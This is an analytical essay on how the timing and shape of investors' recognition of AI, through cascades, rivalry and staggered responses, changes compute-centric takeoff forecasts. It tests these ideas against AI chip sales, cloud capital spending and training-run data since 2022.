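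A cascade doesn't become harder to break as more people join it, because their choices reflect only the few hints that started it. Bikhchandani, Hirshleifer and Welch found that public news can break a cascade even when the news is less informative than one person's private hint. They suggest a possible example in a New Mexico village, where the share of growers planting a new hybrid corn rose from zero in 1945 to 60% in 1947, then fell to 3% in 1949. The hybrid yielded three times as much, but the villagers decided that it tasted worse. They could have given it up without any cascade, because they had eaten it and disliked it. AI customers could likewise try a product, find it disappointing and stop paying.

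News can also correct mistakes. With hints that are right 75% of the time, a cascade settles on the right choice in 81% of cases. An average of ten public announcements per thousand people raises that to 98%. Benchmarks and company accounts provide frequent public tests of AI, so a mistaken refusal to invest should end sooner than the basic model implies.

A reversal can be sudden even if the bad news arrived slowly. *Business as Usual, Market Crashes, and Wisdom after the Fact* (Caplin and Leahy, 1994) describes three stages. Companies carry on with projects and keep their doubts to themselves. Eventually the most pessimistic stop. The others see how many have stopped, and if the proportion is large, they all stop too. The model's application to investment concerns companies leaving, so it bears more directly on the end of an AI boom than on its beginning, though the model is often a natural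 reference for sudden change in general.

Cunningham tested that model on 258 projects to build or upgrade chip plants between 1995 and 2002. Companies suspended or cancelled 39 of them, in two clusters from 1996 to 1998 and from late 2000 to early 2002. Among plants installing a new generation of larger silicon wafers, a 1% increase in the number of other suspensions raised the probability of suspension by 3.6%. Plants using standard technology were less likely to stop when others did, presumably because a rival's departure left more of the market for them. With only 39 stoppages, it is hard to rule out common shocks to demand as an explanation, although the analysis controls for sales, region and year. If the pattern holds for AI, companies making novel and uncertain investments would pull back together, while suppliers of established components might continue, hoping to outlast each other.

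### Does rivalry make companies move together?

Waiting is worth less if a competitor may take the market in the meantime. *Real Options and Preemption under Incomplete Information* finds that a company's bar can be anywhere between the break-even point and the level a monopolist would choose, depending on how much it fears that a rival will move first. In the data-centre example, that fear could lower the bar from $143 billion to as little as $100 billion. Each rival's move strengthens the fear, which makes companies' decisions bunch together.

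The effect of rivalry is too small to cause a jump by itself if bars differ as widely as assumed here. The drop from $143 billion to $100 billion is 0.16 orders of magnitude, and the tipping condition requires 1.25. Rivalry could tip a group of companies whose bars had a standard deviation of about 0.06 orders of magnitude, which means they agree to within about 15%. The large cloud companies are the most likely to agree this closely because they have similar customers and access to the same chips, but that would be close agreement even for them.

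Rivalry has a larger effect when a company also has existing profits to lose. Suppose the same $100 billion data centre would earn back only $60 billion, but without it a rival's AI would destroy $50 billion of the company's existing profits. Building is then worth $110 billion to the company, even though the project would lose $40 billion on its own. A search or software company might therefore follow a rival into AI long before AI had proved valuable enough for it to invest without that threat. Unlike a cascade, this motive gets stronger as more rivals join, and a discouraging news story won't remove it while the rivals keep building.

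Scarce chips work against bunching. In the last section's example of a shared supply, chips ended up costing 2.6 times as much, which raises a latecomer's threshold by about 0.4 orders of magnitude. That could more than cancel the loss of option value. But a company that expects the shortage has a reason to order before it arrives, so scarcity can bunch the early orders and then hold back everyone who didn't order early.

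Companies also have little reason to race anyone who isn't a rival. Cloud companies compete with each other for customers, and memory makers with other memory makers, but an electricity company doesn't lose its market because a cloud company invested first. Rivalry is therefore more likely to produce several small switches than one large one. Suppose rivalry made all three cloud companies in the supply chain at the end of the last section switch in year 0, instead of years 0, 3 and 6. Construction would still end up on the path that a single switch in year 4.4 would produce, because it would be waiting for electricity.

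## What does the shape of recognition change in predictions of takeoff?

A takeoff forecast predicts when full automation will arrive and how long takeoff will last. Recognition can change one without the other. If every milestone is a year later, full automation is too, but takeoff lasts as long as before. If only the start of takeoff is a year later, takeoff is a year shorter and full automation comes on the same date.

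As with the spending paths, the shapes need the same midpoint to be compared fairly. Otherwise, a difference in timing could be mistaken for an effect of shape.

### Most of the response can come before takeoff

In Davidson's best guess, the 6% trigger comes 1.3 orders of magnitude of effective compute before takeoff starts at 20%. *Takeoff speeds report* assumes wake-up comes before takeoff, which Davidson thought very likely, though not certain. If AI did 20% of the work, people could move to the remaining 80%, which would have 25% more workers per task. He expected this to raise world output by about 25%, or roughly $20 trillion a year, which would be hard to overlook.

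A gradual or staggered response could begin sooner, perhaps when AI can do 1% of tasks. On the FTM's automation curve, 1% and 20% are 1.9 orders of magnitude apart, about half the distance from 20% to full automation. The table shows how long it would take to go from 1% to 20% at different speeds.

| Growth of effective compute | Orders of magnitude a year | Years from 1% to 20% (1.9 orders) | Years if the distance is 4 orders |
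|---|---|---|---|
| FTM after 2030, before wake-up | 0.3 | 6.3 | 13 |
| FTM just after wake-up | 0.71 | 2.7 | 5.6 |
| Fifteenfold a year, as at present | 1.18 | 1.6 | 3.4 |

Actors with thresholds between 1% and 20% would therefore switch over a period of one and a half to six years. The last column uses the longer distance, which Davidson thought more realistic but halved so that users could combine a wide gap with low training requirements. If full automation took 10^30 operations and both distances were four orders of magnitude, 1% automation would take only 10^22. The largest training run of 2022 used over a hundred times as many operations, yet AI revenue was far below the value of 1% automation.

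If recognition is complete by the time AI can do 20% of tasks, the shape of recognition can easily change the date takeoff starts. It can change how long takeoff lasts only through the effects of spending before the 20% point, which may have used up the headroom in existing chips and built up research.

### How headroom shortens takeoff

Davidson estimates that more chips, better chips and better algorithms would raise effective compute by about 0.4 orders of magnitude a year without AI automation. The largest run's rising share of the world's chips adds another 0.31 orders of magnitude a year until that share can rise no further.

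Let *G* be the gap between 20% and full automation and *h* the headroom left when takeoff starts, both in orders of magnitude. Takeoff then lasts for the longer of

(*G* − *h*)/0.4 and *G*/0.71 years.

The left expression applies if the largest run uses all its headroom. The rising share then covers *h* orders of magnitude of the gap, and the slower sources of growth must cover the rest. The right expression applies if AI reaches full automation while the share is still rising.

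| Gap from 20% to full automation | No headroom left | One order left | Two orders left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 orders | 5 years | 2.8 years | 2.8 years |
| 4 orders (best guess) | 10 years | 7.5 years | 5.6 years |
| 6 orders | 15 years | 12.5 years | 10 years |

Under the best-guess assumptions, headroom beyond about 1.75 orders of magnitude makes no difference, because there isn't time to use it. Davidson thought up to three orders of magnitude might remain if takeoff started before 2030. He also pointed out that if AI is easy to develop, takeoff would be faster both because the gap would be smaller and because more headroom would be left when takeoff started.

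The table assumes that the share grows steadily. If Davidson's single large buyer instead made the largest training run a hundred times bigger within a year, a gap of two orders of magnitude would take ten months to cross. Davidson (2023), in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds*, gave this kind of expansion a central role in takeoffs of under a year. He also noted that a rising share had produced much of AI's recent progress and that this rise "can only go on for so long", so progress might be slower by the time takeoff starts.

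### Different shapes with the same midpoint

Consider an example that begins when AI can do 1% of tasks, with one order of magnitude of headroom left. Effective compute initially grows by 0.3 orders of magnitude a year. Recognition by suppliers (here, chip makers and researchers) raises this to 0.4, and recognition by developers adds 0.31 until the headroom runs out. AI reaches the 6% trigger after 1.9 years, when a single switch would affect everyone at once.

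| Shape of recognition | Takeoff starts (year) | Full automation (year) | Takeoff lasts (years) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Single switch at 6% | 3.8 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
| Three-year gradual response, midpoint on the switch date | 3.8 | 12.7 | 8.9 |
| Developers 18 months before the switch date, suppliers 18 months after | 3.3 | 13.1 | 9.8 |
| Suppliers 18 months before the switch date, developers 18 months after | 4.2 | 12.3 | 8.1 |
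| Three-year gradual response, starting on the switch date | 4.6 | 13.1 | 8.5 |

The gradual response with the same midpoint gives the same takeoff forecast as the single switch. AI reaches 6% about four months sooner under the gradual response, but this difference disappears before AI reaches 20%. The forecast would also stay the same if the response lasted a little longer. If it began at the 1% point and kept its midpoint on the switch date, it would finish at about the time takeoff started.

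In the last row, the gradual response begins at the trigger, so its midpoint comes 18 months after the trigger. Takeoff starts ten months later than with the switch, but full automation is delayed by less than five months. A modeller who replaced the switch with this gradual response might attribute the shorter takeoff to gradual recognition, when the cause is the later midpoint.

Staggered recognition changes the forecast, and the effect depends on who moves first. If developers do, they use most of the headroom before AI can do 20% of tasks. Takeoff starts sooner but then relies on the slower sources of growth. If suppliers move first, takeoff starts later and with more headroom, so it is 1.7 years shorter than when developers lead. Full automation also comes nine months sooner, because suppliers have spent three more years improving and making chips at the faster rate.

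In both cases, the largest run uses all its headroom before full automation. An order of magnitude from a larger share counts the same whether it comes early or late, so the date of full automation depends only on when suppliers speed up. Developers can change that date only if they leave some headroom unused, or if AI's contribution to research makes earlier progress more valuable.

These results depend on keeping the pace of AI progress separate from how people respond to it. In practice, investors may respond gradually because AI is improving slowly or running short of good training data. A data shortage could spread out recognition and also delay full automation, even if gradual recognition by itself caused no delay.

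### Early recognition can lengthen takeoff

A later switch delays full automation but shortens takeoff. If everyone switches when AI can do 1% of tasks, full automation comes after 12.2 years and takeoff lasts 9.6 years. If everyone waits until AI can do 20%, full automation comes after 13.8 years and takeoff lasts 7.5 years. A gradual or staggered response that starts much earlier than the single switch it replaces can therefore bring full automation sooner and lengthen takeoff.

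Davidson called a version of this result "counter-intuitive" in *Takeoff speeds report*. If developers scale up training runs before AI becomes very capable, they have no room left for a sudden expansion afterwards. But he did not conclude that they should scale up at once, warning that this might itself cause wake-up, bringing full automation forward by many years and leaving less time for safety research and other preparations. In the example, early scaling by developers could make suppliers switch early too, so that recognition as a whole would come earlier rather than just in a different order.

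*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research*, an essay by a different author, reaches the opposite conclusion about early investment. It treats investment, hardware and algorithms as three pools of possible improvement. An explosive takeoff begins when their combined progress reaches a fixed level, such as enough to automate 90% of cognitive work. The more of that progress comes from investment, the more room hardware and algorithms still have to improve when the takeoff begins.

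In the essay's model, using up the investment pool three times as fast before takeoff raises the maximum speed of progress from 25.5 to 28 orders of magnitude a year. The effect is much larger once the model includes how many AI researchers the training computer can run after training. A hundred times more investment lets that computer run ten times as many copies, which the essay assumes speeds up algorithmic research by a factor of √10, or about 3.2. The maximum speed then rises from 24 to 52 orders of magnitude a year. The essay describes these figures as illustrative and uses several arbitrarily chosen inputs, so the direction of the effect is more informative than its size.

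The disagreement is partly about what "fast takeoff" means. Davidson measures the time from 20% to full automation, while the essay uses the maximum speed near the end. Early investment could lengthen the whole period and still make its last few months faster. Someone who wants years of warning would then prefer early investment, but someone who worries about the fastest stage might not.

A reply to the essay disputes its assumption that the investment pool has a fixed size. World spending on AI chips keeps growing, so the number of chips available for a single run roughly doubles every couple of years, and a developer who waits could have more headroom later. The reply concludes that the essay underestimates the benefit of raising spending quickly now. The objection is sound as long as chip supply is growing faster than the largest run, but if the run is already growing faster, its headroom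 is shrinking even as supply grows.

### Why hardware smooths out a sudden switch

The examples so far raise growth in effective compute from 0.3 to 0.4 orders of magnitude a year on the day suppliers recognise AI. Real hardware would respond more slowly, because growth in accumulated research takes about eight years after the switch to pass 10%. With the FTM's other growth rates, and leaving aside the largest run's share of chips, effective compute grows by only about 0.34 orders of magnitude a year just after the switch, and this rate takes almost four years to reach 0.4.

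A sudden change in funding therefore produces a smooth change in technology. For hardware research, it hardly matters whether a model uses a switch or a gradual response with the same midpoint. If annual research growth climbed from 5% to 17% over four years, centered on the switch date, accumulated research would end up 0.4% higher than with the switch, and chips would be about 2% better. That equals about a week of progress at 0.4 orders of magnitude a year.

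The FTM contains other delays that work in the same direction. Its penalty for duplicated research delays the effect of faster spending on chips. It also separates yearly chip production from the stock of chips already in use. If production speeds up, the stock takes time to catch up, and Davidson found that this slows takeoff slightly.

The date on which hardware research speeds up matters much more than the shape of the change:

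| Hardware research speeds up | Improvement in computation per dollar over the first five years of takeoff |
|---|---|
| Never | 3.7-fold |
| When takeoff starts | 5.6-fold |
| Five years before takeoff | 14-fold |

Starting five years early gains 0.4 orders of magnitude during takeoff, which saves about a year at a pace of 0.4 orders of magnitude a year. Early recognition can therefore shorten takeoff when it comes from hardware researchers, but it lengthens takeoff when it leads developers to take over existing chips. A single switch starts both processes on the same day, which obscures their opposite effects.

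### How AI automation changes these results

The durations above leave out AI's contribution to its own development. Davidson compared FTM runs with and without that contribution. At his best guess, automation cut takeoff from 14 years to 5. Across the five scenarios in *Takeoff speeds report*, it shortened takeoff by a factor of 1.7 to 4.5, and he estimated the overall factor at about 2.5.

Dividing the headroom results by 2.5 would turn takeoffs of 10, 7.5 and 5.6 years into 4, 3 and 2.2 years. This is only a rough guide, because automation speeds up the end of takeoff much more than the beginning.

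To see why, let *f* be the share of research tasks that AI does. If people concentrate on the remaining tasks, each gets 1/(1 − *f*) times as many workers. Suppose progress speeds up by the same factor:

1. When AI does 20% of tasks, progress is 1.25 times as fast. At 50% it is twice as fast, and at 90% ten times.
2. On the FTM's curve, the first 1.7 orders of the gap take AI from 20% to 50% of tasks. People still do 65% of the work on average, so this stretch takes 65% as long as it would without automation.
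3. The remaining 2.3 orders take AI from 50% to 100%. People do 25% of the work on average, so this stretch takes 25% as long.
4. Together, the two stretches take 42% as long, or 4.2 years instead of 10 if no headroom is left.

In this simple calculation, takeoff is shorter by a factor of 2.4, close to Davidson's 2.5. With one order of magnitude of headroom, takeoff lasts 3.0 years. A second order makes no difference, because the largest run's share would grow by only about 0.9 orders before AI reached full automation. Most of the second order would go unused even if the first were somewhat smaller.

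Automation also changes what depends on the date of recognition. The calculations in the next table again start at 1% automation with one order of magnitude of headroom, and ignore AI's small contribution to research before takeoff.

| Everyone switches when AI can do | Full automation, without AI's help (year) | Takeoff lasts, without AI's help (years) | Full automation, with AI's help (year) | Takeoff lasts, with AI's help (years) |
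|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% of tasks | 12.2 | 9.6 | 6.5 | 3.9 |
| 6% of tasks | 12.7 | 8.9 | 7.2 | 3.5 |
| 20% of tasks | 13.8 | 7.5 | 9.3 | 3.0 |

Without AI's help, waiting until 20% instead of 1% shortens takeoff by about two years and delays full automation by a year and a half. With AI's help, waiting shortens takeoff by less than one year and delays full automation by nearly three years. A late developer still has headroom, but uses it on a stretch that AI would have crossed quickly anyway, so it recovers less of the lost time.

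The trigger is not among the inputs that Davidson found most important for takeoff speed. This could be because he ranked inputs by their effect on how long takeoff lasts, whereas recognition mainly affects when it starts and ends. An input can rank low on that measure and still move the date of full automation by years.

The calculation may overstate the effect of automation, because it assumes that automation speeds up chip purchases as much as research. In the FTM, spending on chips responds more weakly. But AI research may be easier to automate than other work. Davidson thought AI might already do 40% of research tasks by the start of takeoff, making AI research about 1.8 times as fast. That would leave less time to use headroom.

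Newer forecasts also leave little time. According to *Risk Ceilings and Development Deadlines* (2026), the AI Futures Project expects takeoff to last 1.5 years if developers keep their usual allocation of computing power and face no regulation. This period runs from AI that automates coding to AI that outperforms top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, so its endpoints differ from Davidson's. In 1.5 years, a developer whose share of the world's chips grew at 72% a year would triple that share, using about half an order of magnitude of headroom.

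### Has anyone simulated another shape?

Nobody seems to have published a run of the FTM with a gradual or staggered trigger. Users of Epoch AI's online version can move the switch, but to smooth it they would have to change the code so that the value that jumps from 0 to 1 at wake-up rises gradually instead. Staggered recognition would need a separate value for each budget.

*An illustrative model of backfire risks from pausing AI research* contains the closest published test. It reports runs of the FTM in which the share of world output spent on computation grows at the same rate before and after wake-up. Raising that rate increased the maximum speed of takeoff, as the essay's own model predicted. The runs removed the switch from this budget but left it in the others. Raising the rate also increased total spending, so the runs do not isolate the effect of shape.

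*GATE* has no wake-up trigger, but comparing its forecasts with the FTM's would not isolate the effect of smoothing the switch, because the two models also set investment differently. The closest comparison would be two FTM runs with the same inputs and the same midpoint of recognition, one with a switch and one with a ramp. The simple calculations here suggest that those runs would give almost the same date and duration, and that giving developers and suppliers separate recognition dates would make a larger difference.

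## Did AI spending since 2022 change pace suddenly or gradually?

OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022 and GPT-4 the following March, so a switch would most likely appear in early 2023. Capital spending by the largest cloud companies turned upward during 2023 and has grown by about 70% a year since. Nvidia's data-centre revenue tripled within a year and then grew more slowly each year. The growth of the largest training runs shows no clear change of pace. In the FTM, world spending on chips and the budget of the largest training run would have sped up on the same day.

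### Capital spending by cloud companies

The annual totals in Vanguard's *Hyperscaler capital expenditures (actual and consensus)* go back to 2020. The 2026 figure includes an estimate for the end of the year.

| | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending, $ billions | 97 | 131 | 159 | 154 | 241 | 416 | 777 |
| Growth on the year before | | 35% | 21% | −3% | 56% | 73% | 87% |

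The largest change by far came between 2023 and 2024, which suggests a switch, but its size depends on the starting date. Epoch AI fitted a single growth rate of about 70% a year to the quarterly cash spending that Amazon, Alphabet, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle reported in official filings from the second quarter of 2023 to the first quarter of 2026. It chose that start because GPT-4 had just come out, so the fit assumes a change in early 2023 and can't test for one. Synergy Research Group's *Hyperscale Spending Spree is Driving Dramatic Growth in Data Center Capacity* covers a wider group of companies, whose quarterly spending rose by almost 180% in the three years to the third quarter of 2025. That is only 41% a year, because the period includes the dip of 2023.

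The 2023 dip also affects the date of the change. Spending grew 28% a year from 2020 to 2022. At that rate, it would have reached $261 billion in 2024, $334 billion in 2025 and $427 billion in 2026. Actual spending was still below this path in 2024 and did not clearly exceed it until 2025. Someone who treats the 2023 cuts as purchases delayed by a year would therefore date the acceleration to 2025. The path is a high baseline, though, because Amazon was building warehouses for the pandemic boom in online shopping.

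Spending growth also kept rising after 2023, from 56% to 73% and 87%, as it would in a gradual response. But a sudden change can produce the same pattern, because these companies also pay for warehouses and ordinary servers. If that other spending stayed at $68 billion a year, while AI spending started at $86 billion in 2023 and doubled every year, total spending would grow by a larger percentage each year.

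| Total spending, $ billions | 2023 | 2024 | 2025 | 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual | 154 | 241 | 416 | 777 |
| Flat $68 billion plus AI spending that doubles yearly | 154 | 240 | 412 | 756 |

In the second row, growth in the total rises from 56% to 72% and then 83%, even though AI spending grows at a constant rate, because AI becomes a larger part of the total. The first three years determine the numbers in this example, so only 2026 tests it, and it fits that year closely. A single switch in AI spending during 2023 could therefore have produced the smooth acceleration in the totals.

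A gradual response also remains possible. In the earlier example of a four-year climb from 20% to 70% growth, spending was never more than 28% above the single-switch path, and the gap closed within two years of the switch date. Published totals for 2025 differ by about as much. Wachter and Wachter used $381 billion for the five companies, while Epoch AI's *Hyperscaler capex has quadrupled since GPT-4’s release* counts nearly $500 billion because it includes new finance leases, under which a company acquires servers and pays for them over several years. Using one definition throughout helps when measuring growth rates, but it doesn't show when a company decided to spend more, because slow construction can make a sudden decision look gradual. According to Platformonomics' *Follow the CAPEX 2025 Retrospective*, Google took more than a year after ChatGPT's release to build noticeably faster,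 despite an internal "Code Red".

### Chip sales jumped first

Nvidia's data-centre revenue changed much more abruptly. Epoch AI lists it by fiscal year, which ends in January:

| Period | Revenue, $ billions | Yearly growth |
|---|---|---|
| February 2022 to January 2023 | 15.0 | |
| February 2023 to January 2024 | 47.5 | 3.2-fold |
| February 2024 to January 2025 | 115.3 | 2.4-fold |
| February to October 2025 | 131.4 (175 at a yearly rate) | 1.6-fold |

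The change in AI spending since 2022 most resembles a one-time jump, spread over about two years, with growth slowing afterwards. It was neither a switch to a new steady rate nor a gradual rise.

The cloud companies' capital spending hardly changed in 2023, when Nvidia's revenue tripled, so much of the early money for AI chips must have come out of other purchases. Nvidia's revenue was equal to 9% of the cloud companies' capital spending in 2022, 31% in 2023, 48% in 2024 and about 42% in 2025. Nvidia also sells to other customers, so these ratios are not shares of the cloud companies' budgets. But they suggest that the shift from ordinary equipment to AI chips was largely over by 2025. After that, chip sales could grow only about as fast as total investment. A model that represents recognition only through total capital spending would miss the first and most sudden part of the response.

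Nvidia's revenue is also becoming a less complete measure, because Google and others increasingly use chips they design themselves. Epoch AI's *Data Insights* reports that the chip company Broadcom shipped twice as much computing power in Google-designed chips in the third quarter of 2026 as in the second. A broader measure is the total computing power of AI chips sold by all major suppliers. Epoch AI estimates that the amount added each quarter grew roughly sixfold in 2023 and has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. Signs of a further slowdown aren't statistically significant and could reflect a pause between chip generations.

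Some of the 2023 surge may be an artifact of Epoch AI's data on chip ownership, which don't include Google's chips before that year. Nvidia's accounts, which don't have this gap, also show a surge.

### The largest training runs kept to their trend

Epoch AI's current figures for frontier models show a steady trend, with training cost growing 3.5-fold a year and training computation about fivefold. An earlier Epoch AI analysis, with data up to 2024, looked for changes of pace. The slowdowns it discusses came well before ChatGPT and depend on which models count as frontier models. The best fit has a sudden slowdown around 2018, with growth of 3.3-fold a year afterwards, but this break disappears if two systems that play the board game Go are excluded. Epoch AI tentatively suggests that growth slowed because training runs above about 10^22 operations needed large dedicated clusters and better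 hardware.

A second measure is the computing power of the machines that developers use for training. *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, a 2025 paper, found that the performance of the leading systems had doubled every nine months, or 2.5-fold a year. Epoch AI's *AI data centers* reports that the record for computing capacity in a single data centre has doubled every seven months, or 3.3-fold a year. The higher figure is only weak evidence of an acceleration, because supercomputers and data centres are different things. Training runs can also grow faster than the machines, by lasting longer or using several sites at once.

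These trends could still mask a change of pace. For a wake-up in the 2020s, Davidson's rates raise growth in the largest run's budget from 75% to 97% a year, so after three years the budget is 1.9 times what it would have been. Analysts have to estimate the costs of a handful of secret projects, and errors in those estimates could easily mask a difference of that size.

### Why the series disagree

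Chip sales add to the world's total computing power, but the size of the largest training run also depends on how much of that total it uses. A surge in chip production may not make the largest run any bigger if the new chips go to other developers or to serving customers.

Between the end of 2022 and the autumn of 2026, fivefold yearly growth would have made the largest run about 420 times bigger. Quarterly output of computing power rose about 75-fold over the same period, so the run's share of that output would have risen five- to sixfold, or about three-quarters of an order of magnitude. If the record data centre better indicates the run's size, the run grew only 86-fold and its share hardly changed.

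Davidson expected headroom to shrink by about two orders of magnitude between 2022 and 2030 without any wake-up, which would mean nearly one order of magnitude by now. Training runs have grown much faster than he expected, but chip supply has also grown faster, so developers have used up headroom no faster than he expected.

Since 2022, the clearest acceleration has come from the supply of chips. This is nearly the reverse of a wake-up in the FTM, where most of the initial acceleration comes from the largest run's share. Because a surge in production takes a year or two to build up the stock of chips, comparing chips in use would reduce this contrast but not remove it.

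### How did Davidson's 2022 expectations turn out?

Davidson's starting estimate was accurate. *Takeoff speeds report* put the AI chip market at about $20 billion, and Nvidia, which had most of that market, had data-centre revenue of $15 billion. Growth after that was much faster than he expected.

| Davidson's figure | Outcome |
|---|---|
| AI chip market grows about 15-fold by 2030 | Nvidia's data-centre revenue grew about 12-fold by 2025 |
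| One buyer could not get $100 billion of suitable AI chips | Nvidia sold $115 billion to all buyers in the year to January 2025 |
| Largest run's budget grows 400-fold from 2022 to 2030 | At 3.5-fold a year, it gets there in 2027 |
| Number of chips grows 10% to 40% a year after wake-up | About 52% to 62% a year since 2024, after allowing for better chips |

The claim about a $100 billion purchase was right for 2022 but held for only about four years. Google spent $51.4 billion in the third quarter of 2026, mostly on technical infrastructure, and about 65% of its infrastructure investment went on servers and networking equipment, according to Fitzgerald. At that rate, Google alone spends around $130 billion a year on servers and networking equipment, although not all of it pays for AI chips.

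In the last row, Davidson's 10% to 40% refers to the number of chips at a fixed quality. New computing power has grown 2.5-fold a year since 2024, but part of that growth comes from better chips, which the FTM counts separately. Dividing by Dean's figure for chip improvement, 1.35-fold a year, leaves 1.85-fold annual growth in the number of chips. Dividing by Epoch AI's 1.49-fold growth in performance per dollar leaves 1.68-fold. As continuous rates, these are 62% and 52% a year. If we include the surge of 2023, quarterly output was 17 to 24 times higher by the autumn of 2026. At 40% a year, the top of Davidson's range, it would have been 4.5 times higher.

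The likely explanation is that manufacturers have been making AI chips in place of others. Davidson noticed this, but expected growth to slow once AI chips made up most production. The shift has evidently gone further and faster than he allowed for. According to Epoch AI, the bottlenecks in 2025 were advanced packaging and fast memory, not the processors themselves. While processors weren't the limit, output of AI chips could grow much faster than total chip factory capacity.

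Davidson's 22% could still be a good estimate of what chip factories can sustain once AI uses most of their advanced capacity, which is roughly what Dean expects after 2027. But it was a poor guide to the first years of rapid spending, because a single switch straight to 22% would have left out the fastest growth.

### How much of the increase is price?

Higher prices, which the FTM ignores, probably explain little of the growth in spending up to the end of 2025. Nvidia's revenue grew at about 1.6-fold a year in 2025. If performance per dollar improved at its usual 1.49-fold a year, the computing power bought would have grown 2.4-fold a year, close to the 2.5-fold growth that Epoch AI found across all suppliers. Buyers therefore seem to have received about as much computing power per dollar as the past trend implies.

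Memory was already becoming more expensive relative to other parts, though. Digital Today, reporting Epoch AI's figures for four companies, put spending on AI chip components at about $22 billion in 2024 and $52 billion in 2025. Spending on memory rose from $12 billion to $32 billion, while spending on everything else doubled from $10 billion to $20 billion. If memory spending had also only doubled, the 2025 total would have been $8 billion lower. Newer chips also contain more memory, so higher memory prices account for at most roughly 15% of the 2025 total, assuming other prices stayed the same.

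Higher prices could account for all of the apparent acceleration in 2026. Amazon, Google, Meta and Microsoft raised their combined spending by 66% in 2025, to $416 billion. Fitzgerald adds up their October guidance for 2026 to between $720 billion and $740 billion, about 75% more than in 2025. But if $40 billion of that pays for higher prices, real growth is still 66%, the same as the year before. Amazon and Microsoft attributed a total of $45 billion to higher component prices, which would be enough to explain the difference. In January, the four companies' plans for 2026 came to only about $640 billion, or 54% growth.

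The quantity figures fit this reading. New computing power has grown no faster in 2026 than in the two previous years. Spending is still accelerating when measured in dollars, but it last accelerated in 2023 when measured in chips.

### Has AI reached the 6% trigger?

Davidson valued each 1% of cognitive tasks at about $500 billion a year, so his trigger corresponds to $3 trillion of work a year. AI revenue is far below that. The research firm Exponential View estimated that global AI sales outside China were $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026 (Bloomberg News, *AI sales start to justify data-center spending boom, report says*, 2026). At that rate, annual sales would be $100 billion, the value of 0.2% of tasks.

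Other ways of counting don't close the gap. Epoch AI's *The finances of AI* reports that China's six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic combined. Synergy Research Group's *Justifying the Explosive Growth in Hyperscale CAPEX* puts the revenue that generative AI adds at large cloud and internet companies at $50 billion a quarter, apparently including gains in existing businesses such as search. That revenue is equivalent to 0.4% of tasks. Even if the $100 billion had quadrupled by the end of 2026, it would be only 13% of $3 trillion.

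But the trigger depends on what AI could readily do, and revenue can be far lower than the value of that work. To get from one to the other, we have to divide revenue by the share of possible uses that customers have adopted, and again by the share of the value that AI companies keep. The result depends almost entirely on those two guesses:

| Possible uses adopted | Value kept by AI companies | Work AI could do, if revenue is $100 billion | Share of tasks |
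|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 50% | $0.4 trillion | 0.8% |
| 25% | 20% | $2 trillion | 4% |
| 10% | 20% | $5 trillion | 10% |
| 10% | 5% | $20 trillion | 40% |

We therefore can't tell from revenue in 2026 whether AI passed the trigger some time ago or is still years from reaching it. Davidson's 2022 inference from low revenue that AI could do less than 1% of tasks had the same weakness.

The FTM's automation curve offers another test, because it ties the trigger to effective compute. With Davidson's best guesses, AI can do 6% of tasks once a training run reaches 10^30.7, or 5 × 10^30, operations with the algorithms of 2020. We can estimate where the largest run stood in December 2026:

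1. The largest known run of mid-2022 used about 3 × 10^24 operations.
2. At fivefold growth a year, physical computation would have risen about 1,200-fold since then.
3. If algorithms became three times as efficient each year after mid-2020, they contribute a further factor of about 1,100.
4. The product is about 4 × 10^30, just short of the trigger.

On this estimate, AI reaches 6% at about the end of 2026. A tenfold error would move the date by ten months, and Davidson's guess about the requirement for full automation could be wrong by much more than a factor of ten. Still, the estimated date is more than three years after chip purchases took off.

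Lowering the trigger would not fix this. In March 2023, the same calculation gives about 2 × 10^26 operations. On the FTM's best-guess curve, AI can't do any of the tasks until 10^30, so even a trigger just above zero would put wake-up in mid-2026. Moving the whole curve down until AI reached 6% in March 2023 would create a different problem, because the 20% point is only 1.3 orders of magnitude further on. At fifteenfold growth a year, AI would have reached it in spring 2024 and could then have readily done $10 trillion of work a year. Two years later, AI companies were earning 1% of that. Such slow adoption would be hard to explain, since "readily" means that firms could make the necessary changes within a year. Spending more likely sped up before AI could do 6% of tasks.

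### What follows if spending sped up first?

Buyers must then have acted on what they expected AI to become, or on fear of what rivals would do with it, so the switch should not be tied to a measure of AI's current ability. ChatGPT fits Davidson's idea of an impressive demonstration well, but it came earlier than his 6% rule allows.

It also makes the FTM's switch misleading for anyone who starts a simulation from today's figures. The number of AI chips has been growing by more than 50% a year. If the model applied Davidson's rates at the 6% wake-up threshold, growth in the supply of chips would fall to 22%. Adding his increases to today's growth would count the same acceleration twice.

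Early spending affects the takeoff forecast in the same way as the early switch in the last section's example. There, with AI helping in research, moving everyone's recognition of AI from when it can do 6% of tasks to when it can do 1% brought full automation forward by about eight months and made takeoff about five months longer. The real effect could be larger, since spending seems to have sped up before AI could do even 1% of tasks.

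Companies that invest in AI before it produces the value they expect also have to finance that spending in the meantime, and the sums are now large relative to the whole economy. Understanding AI calculated that technology giants spent $97 billion in the second quarter of 2025, or 1.28% of US GDP, with perhaps 70% to 75% of it spent in the United States. The $210 billion that four companies spent in the third quarter of 2026 is about 2.6% of GDP. American railway investment peaked at around 6% of GDP in the 1880s, according to one estimate quoted by Understanding AI.

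The effect on growth is smaller than these totals suggest, because the United States imports much of the equipment. *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy* (Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga, 2026) examines investment in information-processing equipment and software, which amounts to about 4% of US GDP and includes much that is unrelated to AI. In the first quarter of 2025, this investment added more than one percentage point to annualised growth before imports are subtracted, but only about 0.3 points afterwards. Over the first nine months of the year, it supplied about a fifth of GDP growth.

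Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of AI servers costs about $4.5 million to install and rents for $6.6 million to $10.1 million a year, so a fully used data centre pays for itself in about a year. If that held across the industry, yearly revenue would be about as large as yearly investment. Yet AI sales were $25 billion in the first quarter of 2026, while the four largest spenders had invested an average of $104 billion a quarter in 2025. Part of the difference arises because AI developers can pay their cloud bills with investors' money, so the cloud company earns its rent before any final customer has paid for the AI. The return on the data centre then still depends on investors' expectations.

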